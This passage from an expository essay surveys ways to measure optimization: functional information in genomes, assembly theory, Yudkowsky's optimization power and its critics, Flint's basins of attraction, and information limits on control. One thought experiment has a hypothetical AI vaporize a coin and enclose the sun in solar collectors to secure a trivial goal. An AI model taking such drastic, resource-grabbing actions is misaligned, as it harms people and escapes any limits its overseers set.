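Adding up the scores of single positions only approximates this difference. Suppose two positions in an RNA must pair, so that working molecules have A with U, U with A, G with C or C with G, all equally often. Each position alone looks completely random and scores zero bits. But only 4 of the 16 combinations work, so the two positions together hold 2 bits.

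This is a case of epistasis, in which the effect of one position depends on what is at another. Adami and colleagues acknowledged that epistasis can distort their estimate. Adami and C G correct for it by also measuring pairs and larger groups of positions, but this requires many more sequences.

### Why counting sites can mislead

A cruder method counts 2 bits for every site under purifying selection, where changes usually reduce fitness. Peck and Waxman (2025) apply it to humans in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?*. The human genome takes about 700 megabytes to store, and at least 7% of it is under purifying selection. That gives 49 megabytes, or about 390 million bits, enough for the text of some 80 books.

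Peck and Waxman then use the NK model, a mathematical model of evolution with adjustable epistasis, to explain why we shouldn't trust the figure. A population starts with a random genome and accumulates one improvement after another until every possible single change would make the genome worse.

Without epistasis, the population always reaches the best possible genome. About three-quarters of the sites have to change, since a random starting letter is wrong three times in four. The final genome therefore holds 2 bits of information per site about what works, and multiplying the number of sites by 2 gives the correct total.

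With maximal epistasis, every site affects every other. A population with a genome of L sites gets stuck after about ln(3L − 1) improvements, which is only 17 for 5 million sites. Any further single change would reduce fitness, so all 5 million sites are under purifying selection, and counting 2 bits for each gives 10 million bits. But selection has altered only about one site in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is as random as it was at the start.

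The true figure is far smaller. In such an irregular landscape, fitness is effectively random, and each genome has 15 million neighbours that differ from it by one letter. A random genome therefore has about one chance in 15 million of being fitter than all its neighbours, so reaching a point where no single change helps amounts to only about 24 bits.

Real genomes lie between these extremes. Epistasis is common in living things, but nobody thinks every site in the human genome interacts with every other. Still, the example shows that selection need not have put 2 bits at a site just because a change there would do harm. Even if at least 7% of the genome is under purifying selection, the information it contains could be well below 49 megabytes.

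Peck and Waxman propose a different quantity, reproductive information, which is how much the theory of natural selection reduces uncertainty about an organism for someone who already knows the fitness landscape. Their fitness landscape lists the expected number of offspring for each type of organism at a particular place and time.

Suppose that 1,024 types of plant could grow in a desert. Someone who had the list but knew nothing about natural selection would need 10 bits to specify which type grows there, having no reason to expect one over another. Someone who understood natural selection would expect one of the 16 types that resist drought, and would need only 4 bits. The reproductive information is the difference, 6 bits.

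This definition doesn't involve counting sites, so the random letters in the stuck genome no longer inflate the answer. It also works with visible traits instead of DNA, and with groups instead of individuals. But it requires knowing the fitness of every type, including types that have never existed. That is impossible for a whole genome, and Peck and Waxman don't offer a replacement for the 49-megabyte figure.

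### Measures that extend beyond life

*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new law of nature, under which the functional information of a system increases over time if many of its configurations undergo selection for some function. The paper applies this law to stars and minerals as well as to living things. For minerals, the function is persistence. Planets form from material containing about 20 ancient minerals, and Earth now has more than 5,900. In all these systems, many parts can combine in a huge number of ways, some process keeps producing new combinations, and some combinations last longer than others.

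Biologists had already objected that minerals can't evolve because only living things do. Wong and colleagues reply that Darwinian natural selection is one example of a more general process. Higgs, who discusses "chemical evolution" and not this law, gives a stronger reason for distinguishing natural selection from that general process. When molecules copy their sequences, a small advantage compounds over generations. A stable mineral persists, but it has no offspring that could inherit its stability and improve on it.

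The law is also hard to test. Calculating functional information requires knowing how well every configuration performs, and nobody knows this for a planet's minerals. Wong and colleagues also allow evolution to stop when a planet freezes or a star explodes, so a system that stops gaining functional information need not count against the law. In 2000, Adami and colleagues argued more narrowly that physical complexity can't decrease in a large asexual population at equilibrium if its environment and genome length are fixed. They reasoned that selection removes mutations that destroy useful information. A biologist can at least check whether a population meets those conditions.

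Assembly theory, developed by the chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker, doesn't require choosing a function. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* (Schwalbe, Wachtveitl and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ways to quantify emergence, the appearance of properties that an object's parts lack. The theory gives each object an assembly index, the fewest joining steps needed to build it from basic parts if any piece already made can be reused. The string ABABABAB takes three steps: join A to B, join two copies of AB, then join two copies of ABAB. ABCDEFGH takes seven because it has no repeated pieces to reuse.

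A long random string also has a high index, so the index alone isn't evidence of selection. The number of copies of the object therefore also matters in the theory. Chance might make one complicated molecule, but a large number of identical ones suggests that something is producing them selectively.

Critics such as the computer scientist Hector Zenil object that the assembly index adds little to ordinary data compression, which also shortens a string by finding repeats. Defenders reply that the index counts steps in building a physical object, not the length of a code, and that compression doesn't measure how many copies of the object exist. The index does differ from Kolmogorov complexity, since the binary digits of pi have low Kolmogorov complexity but a high assembly index because they contain few long repeats. However, compression software that looks only for repeats would also barely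 shorten those digits, so this example doesn't answer Zenil's objection. Because the index doesn't depend on what an object does, it can't be used to measure how improbable a working ribozyme is compared with a useless RNA of the same length.

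## What does the measure miss, and can it be improved?

Optimization power and functional information both measure how rare good results are, but a rare result can be easy to produce. A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) compared two tasks in which a program has to output 10 million binary digits. One is to make every digit differ from the one before it, and the other is to produce an MP3 file of a pleasant song.

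Only two outputs solve the first task, 0101… and 1010…, so a solution measures 9,999,999 bits. Many more outputs are pleasant songs, so a song measures fewer bits. Yet writing a good song is much harder than solving the first task, which takes only a few lines of code.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people see the pattern at once. Someone who submitted random outputs and learned only whether each one passed would take longer to hit the alternating digits than a song. Another comment pointed out that a checker might instead grade how good each output is, which would make the alternating digits much easier to find than a song. If the checker reports how many neighbouring pairs differ, for example, a program can go through the 9,999,999 points between digits, try flipping every digit after each one, and keep the flips that raise the count. Each flip changes only whether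 the two digits on either side of that point differ, so one pass is enough.

Both points are right, because the number of bits determines how much work blind sampling takes, but not how much other searches take. Yudkowsky uses random selection as the baseline because no other search method is an obvious standard. He would compare the difficulty of two search spaces by how hard it is to find an algorithm that searches each one well.

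*Measuring Optimization Power* also explains why people are unimpressed by the alternating digits. People give no credit for solutions they could find without effort, so they use a competent person's output as the baseline instead of random output. Against that baseline, 0101… is almost certain and worth close to zero bits, while a good song is still rare. The baseline would have to be different for a chimpanzee.

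The score can also rise just because the space of possible outcomes grows. One of several criticisms of the measure that Stuart Armstrong published in 2012 concerns a machine that has to print a whole number, the smaller the better. If it prints 0, that result scores 33 bits when the printer can handle ten digits and 66 bits when it can handle twenty.

### Great efforts with low scores

Suppose an AI's only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. It vaporizes the coin, then surrounds the sun with solar collectors to power a search for any sign that the coin survived. All this work counts as only 1 bit of optimization, because a fair coin already had an even chance of not landing heads.

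The low score is correct for the goal as stated, since anyone who put the coin in a pocket would have done almost as well. The solar collectors are only a means to that goal. If we ranked outcomes by how much of the sun's energy someone had captured, the same events would score very highly.

So the score depends on the goal as well as the ability of whoever pursues it. In another of Armstrong's examples, a system that wants to compose a brilliant sonnet scores higher than an otherwise identical system that wants to compose one in the Andromeda galaxy, although the second is plausibly more dangerous. A participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a similar worry, that someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home already has the outcome they rank highest, but few people would call them powerful.

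### Luck, resources and intelligence

A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can bring about less likely results than Einstein can. Armstrong likewise noted that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. Averaging over the possible outcomes of an action removes the credit for luck, such as a winning lottery ticket, but not the credit for resources, such as the king's army.

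Armstrong didn't count this as a drawback, because the aim was to measure how powerful a system actually is. It would be a serious fault in a measure of intelligence, but Yudkowsky defines intelligence separately, as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

"Efficient" accounts for resources, so the king gets less credit for a victory that took a large army. "Cross-domain" accounts for generality. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it could have done nothing if he had kicked it off the table.

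Efficiency is hard to express as a number. Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense. He proposed describing how a system's output on each task varies with each of its inputs, as economists do with a production function.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that dividing optimization power by the resources used is naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations. But if testing a candidate takes only one operation, blind sampling would reach 40 bits in about 1.1 trillion operations, so the first mind may only be guessing. Blind sampling would need about 10^24 operations to reach 80 bits, some 600 billion times as many as the second mind used.

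Yudkowsky settles for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This leaves some pairs of minds unranked. He doubts that production functions would do better. Economists can add up different inputs and outputs using market prices, but two copies of an idea are worth about as much as one, and we can't use market prices to measure how intelligent the market itself is.

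Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that an algorithm's gains on one class of problems are offset by losses on another. Anyone scoring optimization across domains therefore has to specify which problems count and how much. Yudkowsky accepts that no mind could optimize in every possible universe, since most would be random noise. He describes the human domain as fairly simple processes in orderly universes.

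Years later, a reader returned to the original essay and admitted confusing optimization power with the effort spent optimizing, which people often call "optimization pressure". Observers can judge a mind's power by its effects without knowing how it searches, but the effort it spends depends on its search method.

### What would have happened otherwise?

The participant who mentioned television also imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first earns a far higher score. Getting the same taco is also much harder in a desert than in Berkeley.

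A baseline that reflects the surroundings handles the desert case. If a hungry person would get a taco by default on one evening in two in Berkeley and one in a thousand in the desert, getting one counts as 1 bit in Berkeley and about 10 bits in the desert. The participant had anticipated this answer and replied that finding the right default odds is most of the problem. Anyone who knows those odds already knows a good deal about how hard tacos are to get.

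The baseline also has to leave out the optimizer. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know, and you want to compare their route with random turns. You trust your friend, so you expect to reach the airport whichever way they turn. To construct the baseline, you have to ignore your friend's competence while keeping everything else you know.

Armstrong pointed out a related difficulty. A full description of an outcome includes whether the optimizer exists, so no outcome with the optimizer is exactly the same as one without it. To compare them, someone has to decide which differences to ignore. The owner of a cleaning robot can observe a baseline by taking the robot out of the room and seeing what happens. Nobody can rerun the history of life without natural selection, so biologists use a theoretical baseline such as random sequences.

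### How much better is one result than another?

Optimization power can misjudge gambles because it depends only on the order of the outcomes, not on how much they differ in value. Armstrong considered eight equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7. The second best scores 2 bits, and an even gamble between the best (3 bits) and the fourth best (1 bit) also averages 2 bits. The second best is the better choice, since it is worth 6 and the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. If the best outcome were worth ten trillion instead, the gamble would be far better, but both would still score 2 bits.

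If every possible gamble counts as a separate outcome and the baseline is spread evenly over them, getting the best outcome for certain has an infinite score. This is because there are infinitely many gambles, so the baseline gives that one probability zero.

Altair thinks optimization needs only an ordering of outcomes. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that agents need to know how much better one outcome is than another because they choose between actions with uncertain results. Natural selection doesn't choose this way, and neither does gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which just follows whatever direction improves the score.

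*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) objects that most interesting environments involve chance. Suppose one agent reaches the best state half the time and the third best the other half, while another reaches the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time. The ordering of the states doesn't determine which agent optimizes more. Converting the states to bits does, and if there are eight equally likely states, the first agent averages 2.21 bits and the second 1.99. But this treats the bits as numerical values, so each state's value depends on how rare it and the better states are. Someone who likes the top two states equally and dreads the third would prefer the second agent, despite its lower average.

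### Why utilities are hard to use

A utility function gives each outcome a number that shows how much someone values it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few conditions of rationality acts as if maximizing the expected (average) value of some utility function. But utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no natural unit or zero point. Adding 3 to every utility or multiplying them all by 5 leaves the preferences unchanged, so it shouldn't change a measure of optimization.

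In 2012 Altair tentatively proposed measuring how fast expected utility grows, relative to its present size:

OP = (rate of change of E(u)) / |E(u)|

Here E(u) is expected utility. As mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel explain, Altair wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises, and a constant positive score to mean exponential growth. The score works like an interest rate. If expected utility is 10 and rises by 1 an hour, the score is 0.1 per hour.

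Multiplying every utility by 5 doesn't change this score, but adding a constant does. If we add 90 to every utility, expected utility becomes 100 and still rises by 1 an hour, so the score falls to 0.01 even though the preferences are the same. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome. The score is then the fraction of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, converted to bits. For example, if three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, the best accounts for 4/7 of the total, so reaching it scores 0.81 bits.

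This score doesn't depend on the unit or the zero point, but it does depend on outcomes that can't happen. If we add an impossible outcome worth −1,000, the three real outcomes are worth 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004 above the minimum, and the best now scores 1.58 bits. That is almost exactly its score under Yudkowsky's measure, so the imaginary disaster has wiped out the effect of the utilities. (The essay's own complaint is that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but its formula gives Yudkowsky's score in the limit.)

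Another suggestion from the discussion was to divide the gain in expected utility by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. The result does not depend on the utility scale's unit or zero point, and impossible outcomes do not affect it. It is measured in standard deviations rather than bits.

### Utility as description length

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, the AI researcher johnswentworth (2021) converts utilities into bits. Each outcome x with utility u(x) gets a probability q(x), equal to 2^u(x) divided by the sum of 2^u over all outcomes, so better outcomes are more likely under q. An efficient code based on q uses −log₂ q(x) bits to describe x, so better outcomes have shorter descriptions.

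Suppose four outcomes have utilities of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Raising 2 to each utility gives 4, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 8. Dividing each by 8 gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the descriptions take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Each description takes 3 bits minus the outcome's utility, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected description length.

The expected description length is the entropy of the actual distribution plus its relative entropy with respect to q. If the four outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits and the relative entropy is 0.25 bits, so a description averages 2.25 bits. If somebody makes the best outcome certain, the entropy falls to zero and the relative entropy rises to 1 bit, so the average falls to 1 bit. This reduction of 1.25 bits equals the gain in expected utility, which rises from 0.75 to 2.

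One reader asked how this could work for someone whose utility has no upper limit, such as a person who always wants more paperclips. johnswentworth replied that every outcome's description may then be infinitely long, but only the differences in length matter, and the difference between any two is still finite.

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* concludes that optimizing a system means making it compressible by a particular model. A reader objected that the compression may be tiny. Suppose a world takes 100 bits to describe, and someone hates a randomly chosen quarter of its states and likes the rest equally. Picking out one of the states they like takes 99.58 bits, so avoiding everything they hate saves less than half a bit, however strongly they hate it.

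The equivalence is exact, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that it doesn't solve the problem of units, because the number of bits still depends on the scale chosen for utility. If we double the utilities in the example to 4, 2, 0 and 0, the preferences are the same, but making the best outcome certain now saves 2.5 bits instead of 1.25.

### Six requirements that leave only expected utility

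In August 2023, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what a utility-based measure should do. Their measure assigns a score to an action, given the baseline distribution p, the distribution p_a that the action produces, and a utility function u. They set six formal requirements:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
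3. Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change the score.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Choosing between two actions at random scores the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

The sixth requirement means that an action's score is an average of scores for individual outcomes, just as entropy is an average of the bits carried by individual events. A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure be "interesting and not weird", and in particular that it not just repeat expected utility.

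Yudkowsky's expected power fails the first, fourth and fifth. With the three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees 3 scores 0.58 bits, while an even gamble between 0 and 4 scores 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is only 2. If the middle outcome's value rises gradually from 3 to 4, the score for reaching the top outcome stays at 1.58 bits until the two tie, then drops to 0.58.

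It turns out that any measure that meets all six formal requirements is just expected utility with a particular unit and zero point. The proof has three main steps. By the sixth requirement, there is some function f that scores individual outcomes, and an action's score is the average of f over its outcomes. By the fifth, averages of f rank all actions in the same order as averages of u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that two functions can agree on every gamble in this way only if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so f = αu + β for some positive α. By the fourth, the baseline itself must score zero, which determines β. What remains is

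OP = α × (E_a(u) − E_p(u))

where E_a(u) is expected utility after the action and E_p(u) is expected utility under the baseline. The second and third requirements mean that α has to compensate for any change of unit and ignore any change of zero point. Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the earlier suggestion, is one way to do this.

The theorem doesn't quite rule out an interesting measure, because α can depend on the baseline and the utility function in complicated ways. But mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the theorem moderately strong evidence that any measure meeting the first six requirements will fail the seventh.

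A critic of mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel questioned the requirements. Suppose someone wants to maximize their income and could either take a menial job or rob somebody at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so under the requirements it must score higher, but the robbery seems to need at least as much optimization. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization, and that a difficult feat isn't very impressive if nobody benefits from it. The disagreement is over whether the measure should track how hard a result is to achieve or how desirable it is.

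### Garrabrant's measure

The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the sixth requirement. His idea starts from disturbance, which is how much an action changes the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The optimization in an action is the least disturbance that could have achieved a result at least as good. With relative entropy as the measure of disturbance, this is

OP(p, p_a, u) = min D(p′‖p), over every p′ whose expected utility is at least that of p_a

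An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, and the size of that score is the smallest disturbance needed to return to the baseline level.

Suppose heads is the better outcome, and someone biases a fair coin so that it lands heads 90% of the time. Under Yudkowsky's measure, heads scores 1 bit and tails scores zero, so the biased coin's expected power is 0.9 bits. The untouched coin already scores 0.5 bits on average.

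In Garrabrant's measure, the distributions that do at least as well are those with at least a 90% chance of heads. Of these, the one closest to the fair coin has exactly a 90% chance, so the score is 0.53 bits, the same relative entropy as for the switch with a 90% chance of being in position 1. The untouched coin scores zero because matching it requires no change to the fair coin. Subtracting 0.5 bits from Yudkowsky's scores would also give the untouched coin zero, but it wouldn't fix the ranking of the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4.

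The minimum matters when an action has irrelevant effects. If someone biases two fair coins to 90% heads but only the first one counts, the total disturbance is 1.06 bits, but the score is still 0.53 bits. The sixth requirement fails because the relative entropy of a mixture of actions is not generally the average of their relative entropies. Choosing with equal probability between leaving a fair coin alone and biasing it to 90% heads gives a 70% chance of heads, which scores 0.12 bits, while the average of the two actions' scores is 0.27 bits.

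Relative entropy also depends on which distribution comes first. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write Garrabrant's formula with D(p‖p′) instead of D(p′‖p). The table gives the scores in bits for both versions.

| Chance of heads | Yudkowsky's expected power | Garrabrant, D(p′‖p) | Garrabrant, D(p‖p′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 2.33 |
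| 100% | 1 | 1 | infinite |

The printed version keeps rising as the result becomes more reliable, so it would credit the AI that vaporized the coin for being thorough. But it also gives an infinite score for making the best outcome certain if the baseline left any doubt about it, whether that means fixing one coin or a million. With D(p′‖p), one coin can never score more than 1 bit.

Garrabrant's measure solves the problem of units and gives an untouched system a score of zero, but it doesn't resolve the other objections. When a result can only pass or fail, a process that guarantees a pass gets the same number of bits under D(p′‖p) as under Yudkowsky's measure, so the program that prints alternating digits still gets 9,999,999 bits. The score also still depends on the baseline.

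### Proposals since 2024

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system's decisions instead of their outcomes. They measure how much better we can predict the decisions by assuming the system pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. In their method, maximum entropy goal-directedness, they model every level of competence at the goal, from the worst possible to the best, and keep behaviour at each level otherwise as random as possible. They then use the level that best predicts the decisions.

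In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, one that does so 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, and one that moves at random scores zero. This matches the biased coin because, for a single decision with a better-than-random result, the score equals Garrabrant's minimum, calculated as D(p′‖p) with a random choice of action as the baseline.

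The two measures differ when the mouse does badly. Under MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one that always finds it, because both are equally unlikely to be acting at random. They note that one could make the score negative for a mouse that runs away. Their measure doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of utility, and it is zero when the decisions can't affect the goal. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, so a small problem still limits the score.

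Some newer work uses similar mathematics to control optimization instead of measuring it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines "optimization pressure" as a setting that limits how far an agent's choice of policy can move from a uniform baseline. Like the "optimizing power" in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, it is an input to a model and isn't measured from an agent's results.

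*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) also accounts for resources, defining value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress towards its goal. The paper makes explicit that value still depends on the goal, much as information depends on a prior distribution.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) drops the goal from the measure and counts bits of control per joule. It measures control as empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what its sensors will later detect. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable states has 3 bits of empowerment, whichever state it prefers, and an agent whose actions have no effect has zero.

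The village idiot and Einstein differ in optimization power but have equal empowerment, because either could type the same password into the same keyboard. Empowerment measures what an agent's actions could bring about, even if the agent doesn't know which ones to choose.

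## What makes a process an optimizer, and what must it know?

A stone that rolls to the bottom of a valley ends up in a state that chance would rarely produce. So do a room that a thermostat holds at 20 degrees and a species that natural selection has fitted to its surroundings. All three results score some bits, so we can't use the score to explain why the stone seems different in kind from the other two.

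Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) looks instead at how a system responds to interference. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad "basin of attraction" to a small set of target states, despite disturbances along the way. A stone in a valley meets this definition, though only weakly. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, since a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

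One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts with an estimate of x = 1 and repeatedly adjusts x in whichever direction reduces (x² − 2)². If someone changes x to 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their data were changed like this. Some numbers the computer can store fall outside the basin, although Flint counts them all as part of it. With the step size in Flint's code, changing x to −1 leads to the negative root, and changing it to 30 makes the estimates grow until the program fails.

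### Measuring strength by basins and disturbances

The definition suggests two measures of strength. One is the ratio of the basin's size to the target's size. If a ball can start anywhere along 1,000 metres of valley and always stops within the same metre, the ratio is 1,000, or about 10 bits. This equals the ball's optimization power if every position in the basin is equally likely under the baseline. The other measure, which Flint calls robustness, is how many kinds of disturbance the system survives and how large they can be.

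| System | Basin | Target | Survives | Fails after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball anywhere in the valley | Ball at the bottom | A push, or a move to another slope of the valley | A barrier, or a change of shape from ball to cube |
| Tree in fertile soil | Any living tree, including a seed | Tree at its full size | Loss of leaves, branches or even the trunk | Death of the whole tree |
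| Person building a house | Living builder with usable materials | House that matches the plan | Someone knocking down walls overnight | Loss of the builder or ruin of the materials |

Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley lets the system survive more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. But the system also has a new weakness. Changing a single bit of the robot's memory might disable it, and another tiny change might make it carry the ball uphill.

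Flint calls this last property retargetability, and it is perhaps the clearest difference between a thermostat and a stone. Turning a dial gives the thermostat a new target, but no tiny change will make the stone roll to a different place. A tree is in between, since giving it differently shaped leaves would mean altering the DNA in all its cells. Natural selection has no dial, but a change in climate can alter which variants spread.

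The robot is separate from the ball it moves, but a tree has no separate part that optimizes the rest. Natural selection explains where the seed came from, but not how a particular tree grows back after somebody cuts it down.

All these systems eventually run out of energy and decay, so Flint suggests setting a time limit or assuming an outside source of power. The universe's drift towards disorder hardly counts as optimization, because nearly all its possible states are disordered, which makes the target almost as large as the basin.

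### Bottle caps and livers

Some definitions of optimization compare only results. Under one, a system optimizes for a goal to the extent that the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, objects that the cap on a bottle of water would qualify. The water would evaporate or spill without the cap, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

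Filan admits that this example isn't decisive, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a shorter description of the cap than any that mentions a goal. Filan's other example is a liver, which is much harder to describe. Filan would earn nothing without one, and it is hard to think of a change to the liver that would make Filan much richer. Even so, it would be odd to say that the liver is optimizing Filan's bank balance.

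Flint replies that the water in a capped bottle stays where it is, so the target is as large as the basin, and a molecule that gets out won't return. Flint also rejects the question of whether the liver does the optimizing, comparing it to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. In Flint's view, a person earning money in an economy is an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it.

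In the essay, Filan worries that programmers might unknowingly train a program that does its own optimizing, and wants a definition they could check by reading the code. Flint's test doesn't provide this, because it requires running the system and disturbing it, or at least predicting what would happen. In a later review of the essay, Filan still knew of no suitable definition.

A definition that compares results with and without a process can also miss a real optimizer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while the champion Shin Jinseo waits unnoticed, ready to take over if Filan blunders or vanishes. Filan is trying to win, even though removing Filan would make that side more likely to win. Flint's definition seems to correctly count Filan as an optimizer here, at least against a weaker opponent.

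### Selection and control

The paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* avoids the bottle-cap problem by calling a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) responds that this definition excludes powerful systems such as plants. It divides optimization into two types, selection and control.

In selection, a process tries candidates, finds out how good they are, and discards most of them. For example, a program might test thousands of designs and print the best. In control, a process acts once in the world and can't undo its actions. A heat-seeking missile follows one path, adjusting its course as its sensors detect where the target is.

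Selection is easier to measure because its candidates and their scores are explicit, so we can compare the winner with a random candidate. To measure the missile's optimization power, we have to imagine the paths it might have taken and decide how likely each one was.

A chess program does both. It can't take back a move in a real game, but it chooses each move by examining many possibilities and discarding most of them. If it misjudges the positions it examines, it may play poorly even when its search is excellent.

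Demski finds it hard to draw an exact line between selection and control. One proposal is that only the final output matters in selection, while every choice counts in control. A gambler learning which of several slot machines pays best is then a controller, because each pull costs real money. But this test would also make natural selection a form of control, since every organism in an evolving population really lives or dies, and Demski still regards it as selection. Demski finally considers whether the two terms describe ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system.

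### Does optimization exist without an observer?

Altair's definition in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* covers both selection and control. It defines optimization as movement up an ordering of states over time, which requires neither an internal search nor a utility function. A state's rank depends only on the state itself, not on what it will lead to. If the goal is to have a rock sample on Earth, a sample in a rocket about to launch ranks no higher than one lost in an explosion.

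*Order-theoretic optimization* also describes time as an ordering, since we only need to know which of two moments came first. These two orderings are enough to tell whether a system is optimizing, but generally not how strongly.

Altair's definition deliberately includes balls rolling downhill, and agents are only one special kind of optimizer, so Altair accepted a reader's suspicion that a solar flare would count too. *Defining optimization* calls such simple cases "boring" and notes that most people are interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive.

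But surprise depends on what the observer already knows, as with Altair's craters. A reader of Filan's essay went further and argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand how a system works. Bubbles in boiling water grow, move, split and vanish much as bacteria do, but nobody who understands boiling thinks of them as agents. Filan replied that some algorithms seem to be optimizers even to someone who understands every step and could write them from scratch.

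Filan's reply is persuasive about behaviour. Whether a room returns to 20 degrees after somebody opens a window is a fact about the room that anyone can test. The number of bits depends on a chosen baseline, but anyone who knows the baseline and the ordering can check the number. Flint's comparison of basin and target also depends on how we choose to count the states in each.

### How much a controller must know

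A ball can reach the bottom of a valley without detecting anything, but a thermostat has to sense the temperature. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd calculated how much a controller can gain from such observations. They compare open-loop control, which acts without observing the system (a heater on a timer), with closed-loop control, which uses feedback (a heater with a thermostat).

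Touchette and Lloyd measure control by how much it reduces the entropy of the system. Their theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy reduction that a controller achieves with feedback, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without feedback. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's action C, the number of bits each reveals about the other.

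Suppose a switch is equally likely to be in position 0 or 1, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the entropy, because both positions remain equally likely whether or not it flips the switch. If the controller looks first and flips the switch only when it is at 0, the switch always ends up at 1. The controller has then gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy, the most that one bit of information allows here.

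If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it provides only 0.53 bits of information. The switch then ends up at 1 nine times in ten, and its entropy falls by 0.53 bits, which is again the limit.

A controller that could force the switch to 1 wouldn't need to observe the switch's state first, and ΔH_open would be 1 bit. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs block sound without detecting it, but the headphones must pick up the incoming sound to produce a wave that cancels it.

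The theorem can be proved one action at a time. Among the states that lead a controller to choose a particular action, the controller behaves just like a blind one that always takes that action, so it can reduce entropy by at most ΔH_open. Observation has already narrowed down the possible states, leaving an average entropy of H(X) − I(X;C). The final entropy therefore can't be lower than H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH_open, and rearranging gives the theorem.

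A controller can have information and still use it badly. In a game from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a computer picks five random binary digits and a player enters five digits. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. A player who sees all five digits can remove all 5 bits of entropy by copying them, but removes none by entering the opposite digits, because the strings never match.

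*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later generalized the theorem to other measures of cost, and applies similar ideas to reducing drag in a turbulent flow.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem concerns information about the system's state, but a controller's behaviour must also suit the way the system responds. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study how much information an optimal policy gives about those responses. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. Suppose there are n states and m actions, and we have no idea how the system responds. By symmetry, each of the m^n policies is equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best gives us n log₂ m bits. For ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits.

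### How one bit can unlock many

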